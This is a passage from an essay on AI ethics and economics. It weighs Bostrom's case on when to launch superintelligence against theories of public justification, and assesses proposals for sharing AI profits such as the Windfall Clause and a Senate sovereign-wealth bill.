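The best date varies from person to person. Bostrom finds that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. The table applies his formula to an ill 80-year-old with five years left on average and a healthy 20-year-old with 60, again with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

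| | Ill 80-year-old | Healthy 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay for this person | None | About 13 years |
| Chance of surviving to benefit if launch is now | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of surviving to benefit if launch is in 13 years | 6% | 70% |
| Life expectancy if launch is now | 700 years | 700 years |
| Life expectancy if launch is in 13 years | 95 years | 996 years |

The 80-year-old objects that the delay reduces her chance of a cure from 50% to 6%. The 20-year-old objects that haste reduces his from 70% to 50%. If we compare only these prospects, her objection is stronger, and it is stronger still if we give priority to people who are worse off. But they could also compromise on a delay of a little over two years, which would minimize the larger of their two losses. Each would then give up about 12 percentage points.

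The comparison changes if we care more about losing an ordinary lifespan than about missing centuries of extra life. With an immediate launch, the 20-year-old loses an expected 30 years of the life he would otherwise have had, and the 80-year-old loses two and a half. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little value to a person's life, and agrees that it would justify much longer delays. He rejects it because people's doubts about very long lives may come from doubts about frailty and loneliness. This is a fair point about the value of the extra years, but a young man can want those years and still object more strongly to losing the decades he already expected.

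Comparing individuals one at a time can also give extreme results. Frick imagines that a mining company can either rescue Gareth, a trapped miner, or pay for safety measures that cut every other miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. If there are 100 other miners, the measures would save two lives, and rescuing Gareth seems right. If there are a million, the measures would save 20,000, but the ex ante view still favours rescuing Gareth, because he faces almost certain death and everyone else faces only a small risk. Frick concludes that contractualism cannot be the whole of morality. Suikkanen replies that the miners who die could also object to having lived under such a dangerous rule.

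A patient with a month to live is in Gareth's position. Suppose waiting a month to launch would cut the risk of extinction from 11% to 10%. Waiting would take away her only chance of a cure, while launching now would expose everyone else to one extra percentage point of risk. Her claim is stronger than each of theirs, so comparing claims one at a time favors launching now, even though the extra risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It is much more plausible to weigh the others' claims together against hers, as Voorhoeve's principle would if a 1% risk of death is serious enough to be relevant.

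The ex post view might not be more cautious. Endörfer gives a harm its full weight only when it is almost certain that somebody will suffer it. Some patients will certainly die during a delay, whereas a launch with a 10% risk of extinction will probably kill no one. His version could therefore count the patients' objections in full and discount everybody's objection to extinction.

These figures assume that every survivor gets the treatment. Bostrom leaves aside who would benefit most from superintelligence, but for a poor person abroad this may matter more than when it is launched. If she has no chance of being treated, a launch only exposes her to danger, so she has no reason to accept any risk. If her chance is 1% and she would otherwise live 40 more years, her life expectancy after a safe launch is 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years. The highest risk worth taking then falls from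 97% to about 25%. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fits only people who can expect to be treated.

### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström makes three main criticisms of Bostrom. The first is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although his own earlier work did much to draw attention to them. Häggström says Bostrom can then deny responsibility for the reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one perspective. The second is that the models measure people's well-being and largely ignore their preferences. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. The third is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed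 consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom has told critics that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complex ethics. He thinks it useful to work out what each part implies, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. He adds that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He also argues that wanting a long life for one's children favours delay, while wanting the same for one's parents favours speed.

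These replies justify the exercise but do not fully answer the objection about preferences, because people alive today also care about what happens after they die. Even a modest concern of this kind would lead someone to wait much longer. In the example with a nine-year delay, someone willing to give up a tenth of her own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer would wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

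### Compensation, insurance and vetoes

Compensation after the event works for lost jobs and many injuries. If an AI disaster killed some people, compensation could support their families, provided the developer had the money. Governments could require developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund in advance, which would also make dangerous products more expensive to release. Compensation would be impossible if everyone died, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

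Compensation for a risk of extinction therefore has to come beforehand or in the worlds where things go well. Advance payments seemed callous in Jeb's case because he could have had $500,000 instead, but no such alternative exists here. If a dividend started before the launch, people could spend it whatever happened later. A guarantee of treatment would give the person abroad the same reason to take the risk that everyone else has. Neither measure would satisfy someone who simply does not want to gamble with her life or her children's, or give her a say in the decision.

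A veto would give her that say, but it would harm other people. If every individual had one, a single refusal would stop the launch, and the 80-year-old would die waiting. If each age group had one, the most cautious group would decide when to launch. In the example, the 20-year-olds would block a launch until the risk fell to about 13%, while the 80-year-olds would accept 65%. Bostrom also warns that attempts to enforce a pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn a short delay into a permanent ban. A majority vote would avoid deadlock, but the losing side would still face a risk of death it had voted against.

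Under Scanlon's test, someone who refuses the gamble can reject the launch only if her objection is stronger than the patients' objections to waiting. Her case is strongest if she has no guaranteed share in the cure, or if a short pause would make the launch much safer.

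## Agreement among people who disagree about justice

People may object to a way of sharing the gains from AI because of what they would lose or risk, but also because they think it is unjust. Suppose two displaced workers each live on 30 under the market. One thinks the owner is entitled to everything his machines earn, and the other thinks everyone in the world has an equal claim to it. They have lost the same amount, so comparing their losses can't settle this dispute.

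A state that enforces either worker's view owes the other worker a justification. Theorists of public justification look for rules that both can accept, but disagree about whether the workers must accept them for the same reasons.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, consensus theorists think a public justification must consist of reasons that people share or can at least understand as reasons. Convergence theorists let each person accept a rule for her own reasons.

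Rawls, the best-known consensus theorist, wanted citizens to base their arguments about basic laws on shared political values such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. A citizen may support an AI dividend because she believes God commands charity, but she should also be able to offer a reason that an atheist can share.

In the economy of 100 people, a cosmopolitan who applies the difference principle to the whole world supports global priority because the poorest people do best under it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, may support it because extra income does the most good for people who have little. A convergence theorist considers this enough agreement, even if each thinks the other's argument is mistaken.

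Billingham defends this view in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* but describes it as a minority position. One objection is that the utilitarian seems insincere and manipulative if she recommends global priority to the cosmopolitan with an argument she thinks is false. But she doesn't need to offer him that argument, since he already believes it.

Consensus theorists have a different difficulty, because people who share reasons can still disagree about what to do. Two citizens who both value fair cooperation may weigh it differently against economic growth, so one supports compensation and the other supports national priority. Van Schoelandt (2019) argues in *Convergence in the Political Liberal Community* that a community needs its members to converge on outcomes as well as share reasons.

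### The eligible set

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a procedure for finding rules that people with different starting points can accept. *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (Gaus, 2010) begins with the requirement that a state justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister, 2011) explains how the procedure works.

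Each person ranks the proposed rules, along with the option of having no shared rule, by her own standards. We remove every proposal that anyone ranks below having no rule, and any proposal that everyone ranks below some other proposal. The rules that remain form the eligible set, and a democratic vote or some other reasonable social process selects one of them. Nobody has to agree that the winner is best. Gaus argues that if everyone thinks either of two rules is better than none, it would be irrational to end up with none just because they disagree about which is better.

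Suppose four people rank the arrangements in the economy of 100 people. The libertarian wants the state to take as little as possible from the owner, but would accept compensation rather than go without the machines. The Rawlsian applies the difference principle to the 20 residents, and the cosmopolitan applies it to all 100 people. Both break ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. The utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, measured by the logarithm of income. All four also rank a state of "no property", in which nobody enforces property rights and every income falls to 5.

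| Person | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Libertarian | Market, compensation, no advanced AI, national priority, global priority, equal shares, no property |
| Rawlsian | National priority, global priority, compensation, no advanced AI, market, equal shares, no property |
| Cosmopolitan | Global priority, equal shares, national priority, compensation, no advanced AI, market, no property |
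| Utilitarian | Global priority, national priority, equal shares, compensation, no advanced AI, market, no property |

The eligible set depends on what would happen without a shared rule.

| What happens without a shared rule | What remains |
|---|---|
| No property | Market, compensation, national priority, global priority |
| No advanced AI | Compensation |
| Market | Market |

If the alternative is no property, all five sharing arrangements pass the first test because everyone ranks no property last. The equal shares arrangement is then eliminated because all four people prefer global priority to it. If each of the four has one vote, global priority beats the market and compensation by three to one but ties with national priority. The final choice therefore depends on how many people hold each view and who may vote.

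Now suppose that the state already enforces ordinary property, but nobody will build advanced AI until there are rules about who owns it. Without a shared rule, the economy would have no advanced AI. The Rawlsian, the cosmopolitan and the utilitarian all reject the market, while the libertarian rejects national priority, global priority and equal shares. Only compensation is acceptable to everyone, although it is nobody's first choice. If the libertarian were stricter and preferred having no advanced AI to any tax on it, no rule would be acceptable to everyone.

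In *Political and distributive justice*, Van Schoelandt and Gaus find support for this kind of compromise throughout the social contract tradition. On this view, because people reasonably disagree, nobody can demand that shared institutions follow her own controversial theory of distribution, and people have to look for terms they can all live with. In the example, the Rawlsian would have to give up her claim that the displaced workers should get 90, and the libertarian his claim that the owner should keep 2,000.

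If leaving the benefits to the market counts as having no rule, then the market is what the four get when they fail to agree. The libertarian ranks it first, so he has no reason to compromise and can veto everything else. The other three would all rather have no advanced AI than the market, but they can't remove it as the default.

### Whether the market is a neutral default

Gaus accepts that markets need law to enforce property rights. But he thinks that redistribution adds coercion, and that some people, whom he calls "Millians", regard coercion as especially bad. Because every member of the public can veto a rule, the Millians shift the set of eligible rules towards lower taxes. In his 2011 book *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus concluded that the best-justified system was a market economy with a modest safety net.

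*Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* challenges this conclusion with an argument from G. A. Cohen. Suppose one person owns a town house and a country house, and another is homeless. A state that transfers the town house to the homeless person must threaten the owner if he refuses to hand it over, and the homeless person if she tries to seize the country house. A state that transfers nothing must threaten the homeless person if she tries to take either house. Each policy involves two threats, but under the second the state directs both at the homeless person.

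The same is true of income from AI. Under compensation, the state makes the owner give up 350. Under the market, it uses police and courts to stop anyone else from taking that 350. Patents are an even clearer case, because they forbid engineers to build a similar machine with their own tools and materials. The state also enforces contracts that people may have accepted because they had little choice. The owner's 2,000 depends on all these rules, and the other 99 people can ask for a justification of each.

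Gaus replies that people would agree to private property before they considered taxes. Property gives each person an area of life in which her own judgement is final, so people with different values don't have to negotiate over everything. If they have already justified property rights to one another, a state that enforces those rights does not wrong anyone, but a state that taxes property to reduce inequality has to justify an intrusion. We think this way about kidneys. A state that stops people from stealing them is not coercive in the same sense as one that takes them for redistribution.

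This reply supports some private property, but it doesn't show how much. Owning a home and some savings can give a person an area of life under her own control. Gaus would need a further argument to show that she also needs the exclusive right to machines that produce half the world's income. Transfers also give recipients more control over their own lives. Gaus could answer that recipients have no right to the money, but that is what he set out to prove. If we began with widely shared ownership and required everyone's consent before moving towards the market, the same method would protect shared ownership.

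In *Coercion, Value and Justice*, Hemmingsen argues that any conception of justice coerces the people who lose by it, who therefore deserve compensation. He concludes that the state should equalise wealth insofar as wealth helps people pursue their ends. But wealthy owners lose by that policy and may reject the conception of justice behind it, so his argument seems to entitle them to compensation too.

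The example of the two houses shows that the market is coercive, but not that every arrangement is equally coercive. Lister points out that we can't measure coercion by counting prohibitions. We have to judge how much the forbidden actions matter. A society with freedom of conscience and many traffic lights interferes with people more often than a society with neither, but it is not more coercive.

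One such judgement, in the critique of Gaus, is that coercion is worse for people with few options. For example, a ban on using the bus is a minor inconvenience to someone with a car and a serious loss to someone without one. This suggests that a tax on the owner is less objectionable than laws that keep a poor person from using any of the owner's property. I find no neutral measure that a libertarian would have to accept, because he may think that how the owner acquired his property matters more than how many options people have left.

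### Vetoes over economic policy

The three eligible sets in the example differ because each results from a different way of dividing the question. If people consider property and taxes together, they compare each package with having no property. If they treat property as settled and consider taxes separately, the libertarian can veto the taxes. Lister argues that the choice of how to divide the question can decide the result in advance.

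He illustrates the problem with state support for high culture. Almost everyone would rather have both property rights and subsidised opera than neither, so a combined vote makes the subsidy eligible even if many people reject it. This looks like a trick, and a libertarian could say the same about combining property with redistribution. The cases differ because some people reasonably support property rights only if the poor get help, while nobody supports them only if opera is subsidised. Property rights keep the poor away from resources they need, so these people can't say whether they accept property until they know about the taxes.

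Gaus treats two issues as separate only if every reasonable person does. Lister objects that this gives too much influence to whoever sees the most connections between issues, since that person can force everyone to vote on very large packages. A stricter rule would require unanimous support for each increase in coercion. Lister reports that Gaus rejects this rule, but Lister thinks anyone who wants all coercion justified has to accept it, because otherwise unpopular measures can pass as part of popular packages. If redistribution counts as extra coercion, the stricter rule makes what Lister calls the "barely reasonable libertarian" almost a dictator.

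Lister concludes that reasonable people will disagree about how to combine issues and measure coercion, and therefore about which laws are eligible. Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, describes the resulting dilemma. If a law is legitimate only when everyone agrees that it is publicly justified, hardly any law will be legitimate. If a law can be legitimate without such agreement, the state may enforce laws on people who think those laws are not publicly justified, which seems inconsistent with the theory. Billingham defends the second option.

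Jonathan Quong avoids the veto by requiring people to share the reasons for a law, not to agree on the law itself. In his view, a disagreement can block a law only when people have no common premises, not when they weigh common premises differently. He holds that reasonable people accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens, so their disputes about justice always have common premises. A majority may therefore adopt national priority despite a libertarian's objection, as long as shared political values plausibly support it.

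Lister replies that Quong gets this result from his definition of "reasonable", and that a similar definition would also give people common premises about what makes a life good. The state could then subsidise human jobs on the grounds that work is part of a good life, which is the kind of law Quong wants to exclude. Someone who doesn't mind such laws can accept Lister's point and keep Quong's answer to the veto. That answer is a bigger problem for libertarians who deny that society is a cooperative scheme at all, because Quong's theory doesn't guarantee them a reason they can accept.

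### Several principles of reciprocity

Jeppe von Platz, a political philosopher, also thinks that people can reasonably accept more than one arrangement, but he gives them a choice of principles. *Can Democratic Equality Justify Capitalism?* (Franken 2024) sets out and criticises his proposal. Von Platz agrees with Rawls that fair terms must benefit everyone who cooperates, be reasonable for free and equal people to accept, and let nobody gain at others' expense, but he denies that only the difference principle meets these conditions. If society guarantees a minimum, he thinks citizens may also choose equal shares, the greatest expected utility, or "equity", which means reward in proportion to contribution.

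This leaves a wide range of outcomes. Among the 20 residents, a displaced worker gets 90 under the difference principle, but 50 if average income is maximised above a minimum of 40. Von Platz would leave the choice to democratic politics and bargaining between workers and owners.

Franken argues that utility doesn't belong on the list. He imagines an economic council that gives a few lottery winners almost everything and everyone else just enough to live on, because the winners' luxuries raise average happiness more than an even division would. Everyone had the same chance of winning, but Franken doubts that the losers could reasonably accept the result. Von Platz can't answer that citizens would have accepted the lottery before they knew who would win, because his citizens choose with full knowledge of their positions. A higher minimum would make the losers' lives better, but Franken would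 still object that the council trades their welfare against other people's.

Von Platz also argues that the remaining principles rule out welfare-state capitalism, in which a small group may own most of the capital while the state guarantees a minimum. For equal shares, this follows almost directly from the definition. He assumes that such a system fails the difference principle. Equity is harder to assess, because it depends on how we measure contribution.

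In a competitive market, employers pay equally skilled workers what the last one hired adds to output. Suppose some machines produce nothing without staff, 50 with one worker, 59 with two and 60 with three. The third worker adds 1, so each worker gets 1 and the owner keeps 57. Franken prefers the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that gives each participant the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. Each worker would then get about 5.9 and the owner 42.25.

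The measure assigns no share to people whose work no longer adds to output. If the machines could produce 60 by themselves, the workers' Shapley value would be zero. Equity would then leave them with only the social minimum, which von Platz describes as a guarantee for "working members of society". His version of social democracy also guarantees everyone a job, but if machines did nearly all useful work, the state might have to invent jobs to keep that promise.

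Von Platz suggests elsewhere that a division can be fair without following any of these principles, as long as workers and owners negotiate as equals. Franken replies with the example of a worker who accepts a very low first offer because she hates confrontation. If fairness depends only on the negotiation, her pay is fair however much she produces. Franken thinks we also need a principle that applies to the result.

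### Forst's criteria and the power to decide

Forst (2014), in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, thinks this debate pays too much attention to what people receive, when the basic question is "not what you have but how you are treated". He notes that philosophers often picture justice as a mother dividing a cake. They discuss the size of the slices but seldom ask who made the cake or who gets to divide it. A dictatorship that met everyone's basic needs might be better than a very poor democracy, but in Forst's view it would not be more just.

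A libertarian might veto taxes because he rejects them, yet expect a Rawlsian to obey property laws that she rejects. This would violate Forst's version of reciprocity, because he would be claiming a veto that he denies her.

An owner fails to respect displaced workers' own values if he substitutes his for theirs and dismisses their objections by telling them they will be happier without jobs. A cosmopolitan also fails to respect those values by telling the workers that they would support global priority if they understood their true interests.

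Forst's criterion of generality requires reasons that everyone relevantly affected could share, so a few rich countries could not justify worldwide AI patents by considering only their own citizens' reasons. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Forst sometimes speaks of people affected by a rule and sometimes of people subject to it. These groups can differ, since a worker abroad may lose income because of another country's AI laws without having to obey them. People can also be affected to different degrees, so it is unclear whether they should all have an equal say.

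Forst divides justice into two stages. Society must first give everyone the rights, information and practical means to demand reasons and challenge decisions. Citizens can then use these to decide how to distribute income and other goods. Forst keeps the kind of veto over inequalities that Rawls gave the worst-off, but does not tie it to the difference principle. Citizens might choose compensation or national priority, as long as the people left with the least had real power to contest the choice. In *The Justification of Basic Rights* (2017), he adds that people have a right to help decide what their basic rights are, as well as to be protected by them.

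Forst's approach also changes how we should see gifts from AI companies. He separates people who are poor because of a natural disaster from people who are poor because others exploit them. Both need help, but only the second group is owed it as a matter of justice. He quotes Kant, who doubted that a rich man's help counts as beneficence when an unjust government made him rich and others needy. If an AI company owner's fortune depends on patent laws that he could not justify to people abroad, a donation to them is at least partly a repayment.

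### Whether real people can apply the test

In *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, Besch sympathises with Forst's aims but argues that nobody can use Forst's test to find out which rules are justified. The problem depends on what it means to be able to accept a rule.

If everyone affected must be able to accept a proposal from their actual point of view, one stubborn person can block almost anything. Besch gives the example of a law against marital rape. Some husbands believe they are entitled to force their wives to have sex, so they can't accept the law. Other people can't accept a rule that permits it. The test would justify neither the ban nor the permission. Similarly, a committed libertarian could block every tax on AI, and a committed egalitarian could block the property rules that would apply without such taxes.

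Forst can avoid this result by counting only reasonable objections. But Besch reads him as defining a reasonable objection as one that passes the same test of reciprocity and generality, which leads to a regress. Suppose the owner objects to compensation because it would discourage investment. His objection counts only if nobody can reasonably reject it. A displaced worker rejects it because her livelihood matters more, so we have to ask whether anyone can reasonably reject her reason, and so on. More information about investment or livelihoods wouldn't help, because applying the test never settles what would make any of these objections reasonable.

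Besch would decide on other grounds what counts as reasonable and how much influence each person should have. This would end the regress, but a libertarian and a cosmopolitan may disagree about those grounds too. Forst's ban on claiming what one denies to others is easier to apply, and Besch regards it as unproblematic. The ban rules out the libertarian's one-sided veto, but supporters of compensation, national priority and global priority could all comply with it.

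## Proposed sharing schemes and the objections to each

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI include thresholds, tax rates and rules about who gets paid. People who agree on a principle can still object strongly to these details, and sometimes a small change to a scheme would resolve their objections.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall. The company would sign a contract with a separate organisation, which would receive the money and distribute it around the world. They illustrate the idea with these rates:

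| Slice of yearly profits, as a share of world output | Part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits within its slice, as with income tax. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away nothing from the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% and a fifth of the last 1%. That comes to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. The amount owed doesn't jump when profits enter a higher slice, so a company that earns more always keeps more.

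Companies are easier to sign up before anyone knows which of them will win, because the promise then costs each one very little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting by 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the cost of signing at about $650 million. If the same payments were ten years away and the company had a 10% chance of owing them, the cost would be about $170 billion by the same method, or 260 times as much.

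Waiting also makes signing harder to defend in court. Many American companies fall under Delaware law, which lets directors give money away if the gift is reasonable and serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, so the argument weakens as that cost rises. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than most companies because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh other goals against profit.

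We now have a fair idea of which companies might earn windfall profits, but not of how large those profits will be. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company with estimated profits above 0.1% of world output. That threshold is now about $117 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). At that price, it would have to earn $175 billion a year to give investors a 10% return without further growth. But the 20% rate starts at about $1.17 trillion of profit, and nobody knows whether any company will earn that much.

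No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. An owner's best reason for refusing is that rivals who haven't signed could offer investors higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could give away shares instead of cash, then raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim to the windfall. This would protect new investors, but only by paying them before the people the clause is meant to help. A promise that took effect only after a company's main rivals had signed might work better.

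Displaced workers can object that the amount shared under the clause depends on the size of companies rather than on what workers lose. If the economy of 100 people were the whole world, and the owner's 2,000 under the market were one company's profits, that company would give away 882. Ten independent companies of equal size with the same combined profits would give away only 330 in total, and 60 would give away 18. The workers would have lost their jobs in every case. Signatories could meet this objection by basing the rates on the whole industry's combined profits.

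Other residents may ask why a private contract should decide where the money goes when an elected government could tax it. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes are often more legitimate, and suggest that an independent body could let a well-designed tax replace the clause. This would answer that objection, but not the objection that the clause leaves control of the AI with the company. Any shares the company gave away would carry no votes.

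The clause is unusually favourable to people abroad because the money would go to people everywhere. Governments tend to spend taxes on their own voters, as O'Keefe pointed out in a 2019 talk. People abroad could still object that they depend on a gift over which they have no say. O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of such a gift failing. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made a fortune from Congolese uranium, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor turned it down because he did not want people to notice how large the profits were. To prevent this, recipients could elect some of the people who distribute the money, or have the right to challenge their decisions in court.

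Companies might also try to escape the contract once it became expensive. To stop a company from hiding profits in subsidiaries, O'Keefe and colleagues would count the subsidiaries' profits as the company's own. If a company sold its AI to another that had not signed, the contract would apply to the proceeds. O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident that courts could enforce the contract against one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

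### Senator Sanders's bill

A compulsory scheme would not depend on companies agreeing to it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would give a public fund half the shares in every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies would issue new shares to the fund, so someone who owned 10% of a company would then own 5%. According to the bill's summary, companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

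The bill would share power as well as income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. The bill allows these directors to put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit.

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's share prices and that a 5% yearly dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of about 343 million Americans. If it were shared among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43.

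The bill does not guarantee even the first of these figures. It only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, and Congress could use the money for housing or health care instead of direct payments. The companies would also have to produce the cash. The fund would hold the same kinds of shares as private owners, so paying it a 5% dividend would mean paying every shareholder 5%, or $700 billion a year in total. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, notes that several of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it got for nothing, which is true but doesn't help anyone who has come to rely on the payment. Alaska's oil fund, one of the bill's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

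Owners object to losing half their shares to the tax, and The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* points out that taking so much raises constitutional questions. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that government directors would also slow innovation. Sanders's office describes the tax as "one-time", but it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares.

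Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, the fund owns half of it, and the company sells new shares for $100 million to build a data centre that is worth what it cost. The company is now worth $1.1 billion. The fund must own half of this, or $550 million, and the new investors own $100 million. The original private owners are left with $450 million instead of $500 million. They would break even only if the data centre were worth twice what it cost. The bill could avoid this by making the fund pay for half of any new investment, as the government does under a cash-flow tax.

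The strongest objection from displaced workers is that everyone would get the same payment. A worker whose income falls from $50,000 to $30,000 would get back a twentieth of her loss, and a neighbour who lost nothing would get the same amount. The Next Web reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is exploring a requirement that companies give shares to workers displaced by AI. Such a rule would help this worker more, but it wouldn't help young people whom employers never hired.

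Many other residents already own AI shares through their pensions. Someone with $100,000 saved, a fifth of it in the companies the bill covers, would lose about $10,000 and need ten years of payments to recover it. The fund could give small savers extra compensation, though everyone else would get less.

People abroad can object that the bill's payments don't match its findings. The findings declare that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments go only to Americans. Dividing the money equally among everyone in the world would reduce each American's payment by 96%, and few voters would accept that. Giving a tenth of the dividend to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would still do a lot of good. Each of them would receive about $43 a year, and it would cost each American about $100.

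The economy of 100 people shows how the Windfall Clause and the bill would compare if AI profits were far larger than they are now. The table treats the owner's 2,000 as profit. It assumes that companies pay out all of it and that sharing it does not reduce output.

| Scheme | Owner | Displaced workers | Other residents | People abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2,000 | 30 | 70 | 9 |
| Windfall Clause, shared equally by all 100 | 1,127 | 39 | 79 | 18 |
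| Half of profits, shared by the 20 residents | 1,050 | 80 | 120 | 9 |
| Half of profits, shared equally by all 100 | 1,010 | 40 | 80 | 19 |

The bill corresponds to the third row, which is very good for displaced workers but does nothing for people abroad. Sharing the same profits worldwide would more than double incomes abroad but leave the workers 10 short of what they earned before AI. To correct this, the fund could first pay each displaced worker 20 and then divide the rest equally. The workers would end up with about 58 and the people abroad with about 17, so everyone would have more than without advanced AI.

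Munis thought the bill was unlikely to become law, and it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

### Smaller and voluntary stakes

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a more gradual transfer in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. He estimated that within a decade this could pay every American adult $13,500 a year. The figure is much higher than Sanders's because the tax covers all large companies and all private land, and Altman assumed that both would roughly double in value. The original shareholders would still lose half of their stake, but over about 27 years. That would give companies and savers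 time to adjust, but it would also give owners more time to lobby for repeal.

In June 2026 Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership of shares in AI companies, but not a 50% stake. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) describes a voluntary alternative from OpenAI and President Trump, under which companies would donate shares to the government. Industry sources guessed that each company might donate a stake of 1% to 5%. If the fund included the same companies as Sanders's bill and also paid out 5% a year, each American would get $20 to $100. At the time, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use the shares.

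Owners can hardly object to a donation they are free to refuse. Everyone else can object that, because donating is voluntary, the fund would, as The Next Web observes, be only as large as the industry chose to make it. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Sanders's compulsory-stake bill but acknowledged that it resonated even with conservatives.

The investor Brad Gerstner favours private gifts to Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*, from Fox Business, reports his prediction that businesses and philanthropists will commit more than $100 billion to them within a year. If all of it arrived, it would come to about $1,400 for each of the country's 73 million children. The accounts hold broad funds of American shares, so only part of the money would be a stake in AI. Children normally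 can't withdraw the money until they are 18, and today's adults would receive nothing, even if they lost their jobs.

### Predistribution

Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution, a term the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularized in the early 2010s, means changing who earns income instead of taxing and transferring it afterwards.

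Saffron Huang and Sam Manning applied the idea to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (2025). They criticise plans such as the Windfall Clause for letting wealth and power build up in a few companies before trying to spread the money. They would rather spread ownership, skills and access to AI early, so that more people can earn from it directly. Their proposal answers part of Forst's complaint that debates about justice neglect the power to decide.

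Teaching people to use AI and giving them access to it are popular proposals partly because they cost owners little, but they may not help displaced workers for long. Suppose AI lets one translator do the work of two. The first translator to use it does well, but if every translator uses it and customers want no more translations than before, half of the translators lose their work. Training helps most where people will buy much more of something as it gets cheaper, or where some of the work still needs a person.

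Shares can keep paying after a person's skills have lost their value, and they can also work as insurance. In the economy of 100 people, the nine displaced workers lose 180 between them if AI succeeds. If they owned 9% of the AI company from the start, their share of its profits would exactly cover the loss. If AI failed, the shares might be worthless, but the workers would still have their jobs. Providing the same protection through equal stakes for all 100 people would take the whole company, because everyone would have to get 20, not just the displaced workers.

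Whoever pays for these shares will want to buy them early. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023, when a 9% stake would have cost less than $400 million. After the company's first day on the stock market, the same stake would have cost about $160 billion. If a government had bought it in 2023, today's owners could not complain that the government had taken anything from them. But the purchase would have risked taxpayers' money, since many AI companies that looked promising then have done badly. Other residents could reasonably object to that risk, which a government could reduce by buying a small stake in every AI company.

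People who are short of money may also sell their shares. Growiec and colleagues discuss a version called universal basic capital, which gives everybody an equal right to income from capital. They argue that people should not be able to sell these rights or accumulate more of them, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. The restriction makes the scheme last, but it also means that a displaced worker could not sell her rights to start a business, for example. Letting people borrow a few years' income in advance would partly solve this.

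Predistribution within one country does nothing for people abroad unless the country extends it to them. Access to AI is the cheapest part to extend, since each additional user adds little to a company's costs. But access is worth much less to people without reliable electricity, and it doesn't make them owners.

### Which schemes survive full automation

The best scheme may change once an economy no longer needs human work. In their September 2026 paper, Growiec and colleagues compare the main policies at different stages of automation, using their model of inequality in capital, skills and AI.

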